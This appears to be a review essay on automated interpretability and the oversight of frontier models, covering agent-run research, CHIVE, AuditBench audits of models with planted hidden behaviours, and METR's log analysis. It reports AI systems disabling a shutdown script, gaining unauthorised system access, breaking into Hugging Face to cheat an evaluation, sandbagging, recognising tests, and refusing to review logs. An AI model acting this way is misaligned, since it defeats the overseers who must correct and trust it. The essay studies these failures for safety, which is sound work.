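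*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two attempts at more open-ended research that went badly. Researchers who had written their own papers on the same topics reviewed the agents' work. The agents' paper on the personas of language models got 2 out of 6, and their paper on TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, got 1. Neither reviewer found a novel contribution.

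This fits the idea that agents need a clear test of success, but two papers are very little evidence. The successful projects also differed from the unsuccessful ones in their subject, budget and models. *InterpBench* would allow a cleaner experiment because its circuits are known. Some agents could learn after each attempt how close they were to the true circuit, while others saw only a faithfulness score. If the first group proposed better hypotheses, the difference would be due to the clearer test.

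### Noticing what doesn't fit

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in the IOI circuit because they expected the model to fail without its three Name Movers, but its performance dropped only 5%. Without that expectation, such a small drop would not have stood out. A search pipeline makes no prediction about what a component does, so its results can't contradict one. An agent that states a hypothesis does make predictions, and the one running on Claude in Khan and colleagues' study found a backup head after its prediction failed. But an agent needs a test that its hypothesis could fail, and Khan and colleagues found that testing was the weaker part of the agents' work.

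To measure this loss, researchers could plant odd results in experiments and count how often people and agents mention them unprompted. The 936-agent study recorded many cases in which agents caught mistakes and others in which they misread them, but it did not run this test.

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents made a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims before publication. Agents also recomputed the main findings of some studies from the saved output and got the same result for every claim they checked. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews at a cost of under four cents each. When its referees stopped working because the credit had run out, the agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions instead and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. For example, one script had replaced failed attempts with the correct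 answer. Another agent saw the editor's warning, checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

Referees that read only the text were much less useful. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. When an editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data, 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned a paper's main conclusion. So did 24 of the 120 minor ones, which suggests the referees were also poor at judging which problems mattered.

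Agents had more trouble deciding what an odd result meant. In one case, they plotted thousands of error messages caused by exceeding a limit on requests. They noticed the anomaly but interpreted it as a "collapse" in an AI system's ability to improve itself. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. The agent in the TabPFN paper made a similar mistake when it found a few signals inside the network unhelpful and concluded that no internal signal would work.

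The same mistake in interpretability would be to remove an attention head, see no change and conclude that the head does nothing. Wang and colleagues' result shows why that conclusion is unreliable.

People also miss a lot. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a trial in which 522 peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors in a paper. In another study it covers, an agent tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. Automation may well be a gain for errors that someone can find by rerunning the work. The claim that people are better at recognising an unexpected mechanism is still an argument from well-known examples, and nobody has counted the anomalies that human researchers saw and ignored.

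### What people understand afterwards

A researcher who explains a circuit by hand learns things that never reach the final paper, such as which explanations failed and how the network usually responds to patching. Someone who only reads an agent's report might not learn these things. An experiment could test whether this matters by having some researchers work out a circuit themselves while others study an agent's account of it, then asking both groups to predict the results of new interventions. No such experiment seems to exist, so there is less evidence for this loss than for any of the others.

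In mathematics, a theorem can be proved before anyone understands the proof. According to Torres, mathematicians have organised the GRH Polymath project, named after the generalised Riemann hypothesis, to extract a readable proof from a computer-verified, AI-generated one that no one yet understands. Mathematicians can rely on such a theorem while they try to understand its proof. In interpretability, the explanation is usually the goal, so an accurate one that nobody could follow would be of little use to people.

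Agents can avoid leaving people in that position by explaining their work. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper about its method before training began, and a second model rejected the method if the code didn't match the paper. The agents in Wesley's study wrote explanations along with their constructions. But the writing isn't always clear. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called it "dense and heavily hedged, often to the point of obscuring what was actually done". The alignment agents' methods also became more complicated during each run.

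How much people understand will depend on which parts of the research they keep doing themselves. In Goodfire's 2025 account of its research agents, people supply the questions and decide what to believe, while agents run the experiments. By November 2026, the agents were also writing the descriptions of individual neurons, but people still proposed the larger hypothesis that neurons are a good basis for explaining models.

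Other researchers have arrived at similar arrangements. Torres describes a team in a protein-design competition that divided its agents into a coordinator, an executor and a reviewer. The reviewer helped, but it sometimes missed mistakes because it shared the other agents' assumptions. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) likewise suggests giving agents the tasks with a clear numerical score, so that people have more time to design new measures and interpret surprising results.

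These proposals assume that people will still be good at the parts they keep. Cammarata may have known where to look for the flaw in InceptionV1's car circuit because he had helped find the circuit seven years earlier. A researcher trained only by reading agents' reports would have to learn that kind of judgement some other way, and nobody has yet tested how well that works.

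## What automated interpretability adds to the oversight of frontier models

Explaining a single circuit in GPT-2 small can take researchers months. The people who oversee frontier models, the most capable models of their time, rarely have that long to decide whether a new model is safe to release or to find out why a released one misbehaved, and the next version is usually only a few months away. Frontier models are also far larger than GPT-2 small. Because retraining can change a network's circuits, researchers have to redo some of the work for each version.

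Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Overseers with access to this text have been able to read it instead of inspecting the model's internals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this method may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning internally, overseers will need a way to inspect it there.

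### Two teams change direction

Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, whose main goal used to be to explain completely how a network's parts produce its behaviour. According to the update, published on 3 December, the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour after it has happened. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

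Recent incidents made the second aim urgent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after someone misconfigured the test environment. In a fourth case, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic blames poor operational security, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The last two are claims about why the model acted as it did, and logs of its actions aren't enough to fully settle them.

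A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that they now judge their work by proxy tasks, measurable problems that stand in for something that matters to safety. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had made progress on the real problem.

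The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activity with few features, and in hindsight couldn't say what a better score was worth. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for. But when researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends collecting examples of it instead.

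Two of the post's examples show when it helps to look inside a model. In one, Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction in the model's activity that represented awareness of being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Access to the model's internals helped here because rewriting the tests to look real would have been difficult.

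In the other example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it, and rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over the task. The model then complied every time, so they never needed to look at its internal activity.

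Some readers think this approach gives up too much. One commenter argues that people rarely know in advance what a major discovery will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its eventual uses. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and wants some of the field to keep doing it. Lindsey's team relies less on proxy tasks than the DeepMind team does, and uses them mainly to check an insight at the end.

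The pragmatic standard is hard for automated interpretability to meet. Much of the evidence on circuit searches and interpretability agents comes from GPT-2 small and even smaller networks, which the DeepMind team considers too far from frontier models to be a good default setting for research. Researchers could apply the standard in a simple experiment by giving an interpretability tool to one of two otherwise identical agents and testing which agent understands a model better.

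### Tools that read activity, against a plain transcript

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on behaviour that nobody had planted. To get enough examples, they built an automated pipeline called CHIVE, which works as follows:

1. **Sample.** Run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
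2. **Screen.** Have a language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** Have an agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, collect new responses each time and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. **Verify.** Have a separate model judge how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

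The researchers turned such experiments into true and false claims about what an edit would do. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 25/30, or 83 points, so the claim about that edit was true. The false claims were plausible because the agent had chosen to try each of those edits.

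Another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some versions of this agent could also make up to five calls to a tool that read the activity of the model under study.

| Tool | What the agent received |
|---|---|
| None | The conversation only |
| Sparse autoencoder | The 15 most active features, with automatic labels, at each of up to 32 tokens |
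| Activation oracle | Answers to the agent's questions about a stretch of activity, from a model trained to give them |
| Natural-language autoencoder | A written description of the activity at each of up to 32 tokens |

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present the last of these tools in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions.

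None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions for either Gemma or the smaller Qwen3-8B. The result held when Karvonen and colleagues replaced the predicting agent with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, varied the number of tokens and tool calls, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool.

The agents did use the tools. In the randomNum case, a natural-language autoencoder's output described Gemma as probably picking a number "between min and max", which helped the agent attribute the behavior to the parameter names. In other cases, the output left out important information or misled the agent, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

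The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see in the conversation. They almost never stated how the two were connected, which is another instance of the gap between localisation and explanation. The natural-language autoencoder stated a cause and its effect for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour. The agent had to infer causes from which ideas appeared near each other.

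Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses that people can test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Opus could guess all four causes from a description of the behaviour alone. That weakens the case for the tool, though guesses are easy to make, and the tool may still have helped people decide which one to pursue.

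The result is a setback for reading activity, but not for automation. CHIVE proposed and tested explanations for thousands of behaviours, at roughly $1 to $2 each, by changing prompts without looking inside the model. Its explanations therefore concern which inputs cause a behaviour, not the circuit responsible. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong, so they scored the agents against the measured results rather than against the explanations.

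### Where prompts can't settle the question

Anyone who can run a model can test an edited prompt directly, so the experiment covers only questions that don't require internal access. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, an online version of the study, one of its authors argues that internal tools should be most useful for other questions. If a model declines to kill someone in a test, for example, overseers may want to know whether it recognised the test. To find out by changing the prompt, they would need a second scenario that the model takes for reality, which is very hard to build. A model may also give an answer whose flaws are too subtle for people to notice. If the model represents the answer as flawed, an internal tool could in principle detect this.

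The same author had thought the tools might also help with CHIVE's questions, but now considers them less reliable. That seems right, because people don't have much reason to trust a tool on questions they can't check when it fails on ones they can, even if the two kinds of question differ.

This affects how companies should word their safety reports. In a post accompanying the paper, Karvonen and colleagues discuss a recent Anthropic report's statement that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This claim about the model's belief is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it known that the bypass was forbidden, and the tools failed to help predict what a model would do in a different situation. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing such claims by changing the prompt or the model's activity wherever possible. They also suggest that reports separate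 what a tool revealed from what a careful reader could have learned from the transcript.

CHIVE's agents could only read a model's activity, because changing it would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. *Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, describes a system that allows interventions. It answers plain-language questions about a model, such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features. Several agents follow the connections in an attribution graph and can strengthen or weaken features to see what happens. This goes further than grouping features and flagging interesting graphs, which language models could already do with few resources.

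The graph-based system was tested on three tasks: finding irrelevant features that a classifier relies on, extracting a secret word from a model trained to hide it, and overcoming a model's refusals by changing its internal activity. On each task, it matched or beat a specialised method that didn't use the graph. Matching those methods is still useful if one system can replace three and save an expert hours of work. But it is weak evidence that the graph contributes much, and the secret word is an unusually easy target for tools that examine a model's internals.

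Karvonen and colleagues explain that when researchers train a model to keep a secret word, the word stays active even in unrelated conversations, so an agent only has to look for a concept that doesn't belong. In the randomNum case, however, the cause was two ordinary words already in the prompt, so an agent looking for such a concept would have found nothing.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

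Despite this difference, planted flaws are the main way to test auditors, because someone knows the right answer. In the earliest tests, the auditors were people. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its own reward system. In another study, auditors who could see only a model's inputs and outputs failed to identify the models that were deliberately underperforming. Such contests are hard to repeat because people who have heard the answer can't be tested on the same flaw again, and four teams are too few to yield a meaningful success rate.

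Agents can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. Sheshadri and colleagues gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive flattery, a quiet preference for Russian interests, or cheating on programming tests. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder method trained them on evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

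In each audit, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 talked to a model, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated the audit 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the agent could use, besides ordinary conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
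| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| These three techniques without the second model | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries from an automated tester with standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Of the five that do, the table gives an overall rate only for honesty steering. Honesty steering was harmful, because the steered models often confessed to flaws they didn't have and the agent wasted effort on them. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on average. Activation oracles did better, as did a second kind of steering, which moved the model's activity towards the pattern seen in a confession.

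Whether internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table shows the average effect of all five on the success rate.

| Flaw planted through | Training against confessing | Change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Up 6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

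Results varied between tools. In the first row, average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% even though honesty steering was 11 points worse than conversation alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%, a substantial gain. But on the same models, continuing plain text succeeded in 86.6% of audits.

No tool added more than 2.1 points on the hardest models (last row). A frontier model that hid something competently might resemble these models more than the easy ones.

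A good tool can greatly improve the agent's chances of finding an individual behaviour. One example was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In the versions that were easiest to audit, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features related to regulation and criticism of governments, asked about them and found the behaviour in 8 attempts. It succeeded in 14 attempts with an activation oracle and 15 with the better prompting tools.

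In another case, a model cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent failed to use this evidence and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of it. Khan and colleagues had found the opposite in small circuits, where agents proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations but tested them poorly. The settings explain much of this difference, because a component in a tiny network can do only a few things, while a large model could have almost any flaw.

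Other studies report more success with tools that examine a model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with natural-language autoencoders beat the baselines when auditing a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without seeing its training data. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Both studies used planted flaws. A company could compare neurons in two versions of its own model in the same way, although ordinary training changes much more than one behaviour.

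*AuditBench* counts an agent with nine wrong guesses and one right one as successful, which is generous because a real overseer would not know which of the ten was right. But the results may understate how useful the tools are, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and stronger ones may use them better.

### Reading the logs of AI agents

When an AI agent misbehaves, investigators usually start with its logs. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the agents were looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments of files on a message board.

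Nobody could read all this, so METR relied heavily on AI agents. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the analysis cost about $400,000 in model use, or roughly $300 per transcript excluding the message board. METR called its own agents "often-unreliable" and warned that they might have made undetected mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that METR found signs of small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out more skilful cases.

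Hall and Thompson measured how well AI auditors read such logs. They tested five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on agent transcripts that METR's reviewers had already labelled by hand. At a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Researchers had induced most of the sandbagging by telling the models to underperform, then removed those instructions from the transcripts. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to review the logs.

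Even a 5% false alarm rate produces many false alarms when few transcripts contain sandbagging, just as it did for the pipeline that tested mostly false explanations. If 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, an auditor with this false alarm rate and an 80% detection rate would flag 80 of them, along with 4,995 that contain none. People would have to review 5,075 transcripts to find those 80 cases, and would still miss the other 20.

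Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are much better suited to estimating how common a behaviour is than to catching every case. The arithmetic supports this, up to a point. If a share p of the transcripts contains sandbagging, the auditor flags

0.8p + 0.05(1 − p)

of them. If it flags 12.5%, then p = (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 10%, even though nobody knows which alarms are real. But the estimate is only as good as the assumed false alarm rate. If sandbagging occurs in 0.1% of transcripts and the real false alarm rate is 5.5%, the auditor flags about 5.57%. The same formula then gives an estimate of 0.8%, roughly eight times too high. For rare and serious misbehaviour, an AI auditor isn't much help even with the average.

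All this work involves reading what agents wrote and did, so it isn't interpretability in the sense of examining a network's internals. Henry points out that METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". METR also could not run the main model involved. OpenAI believes the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running at the time.

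The episode is at least as strong an argument for turning on the monitor as for reading models' internals, which is the lesson Henry draws. Internal methods might have added something if the written reasoning was incomplete, but the DeepMind team acknowledged in 2025 that most of these methods struggle with long chains of thought and with agents in complex environments. More recently, Goodfire researchers found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and trained probes to detect it while a model is running. Probes are built to detect something their designers already have in mind, so they could complement but not replace an agent that searches for unknown problems.

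### Trusting the model that does the interpreting

Automated oversight is circular because people who can't examine a model themselves have to trust a second model to do it. A third could check the second, but then they would have to trust the third. An interpreting model could give misleading explanations, by mistake or deliberately. METR acknowledged that its investigation would not have withstood deliberate deception by its analysis agents.

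Asking the model to explain itself doesn't avoid the problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the models became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well, so the models had apparently learned from the examples rather than from special access to their own workings. Training them to give open-ended explanations worked less well. On new cases, the explanations helped weak models predict behaviour, but these explanations misled strong models because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

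One option is to use a weaker model as the investigator, one that people have more reason to trust, perhaps because it is older and they have studied it for longer. In CHIVE, successful investigations with the open model Qwen3.5-397B cost less than a tenth as much as those with Opus. The main drawback is that a weaker model misses more. Karvonen and colleagues expect a more capable investigator to find more interesting behaviours and explore more hypotheses, and they consider it unrealistic to assume that a frontier model will have an investigator much stronger than itself.

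CHIVE suggests a way to limit how much an overseer has to trust the investigator. Its agent proposed that misleading parameter names had caused Gemma's mistakes, but the evidence was a fall from 26 mistakes in 30 to 1 in 30, which doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. A strong model could propose the explanation, and a simple program or a weaker model could rerun the experiment. Somebody would still have to decide whether the experiment tested the explanation. The measurement also can't reveal a cause that nobody thought to test, so an overseer would still depend on the strong model for ideas.

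Independent checks are a second option. A model from another company could repeat the analysis, which would roughly double the computing required, but even models from different companies share many of their errors. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model audits other models from its own company fairly. A check by a different method is likely to be more independent than a check by a different model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, when natural-language autoencoders suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. They compared the readings with evidence from other interpretability techniques and from changes to the prompts. Such comparisons take researchers' time, and in the cases where internal tools matter most, there may be no change to the prompt that would cleanly test the reading.

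The remaining option is for people to check a random sample. It works well for common mistakes and badly for rare ones. If a share f of the explanations is seriously wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table shows how many explanations people would have to check to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. It assumes each check takes 2.2 hours, as in Bai and colleagues' study of whole projects, though checking a single explanation might be quicker.

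| Share of explanations that are seriously wrong | Explanations to check | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Under two weeks |
| 1% | 299 | About four months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | More than three years |

These figures also hold only if the checker recognises bad explanations. That becomes less likely as explanations get longer and more technical, and is least likely when a bad explanation is convincing.

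Overseers could make better use of the same hours by mixing in cases with known answers, such as models with planted flaws, and measuring how many the interpreting model misses. *AuditBench* makes this possible, but its results also show that the measured miss rate would be hard to apply to a frontier model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, though the groups differed only in how the researchers had trained them. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which group a future frontier model would resemble.
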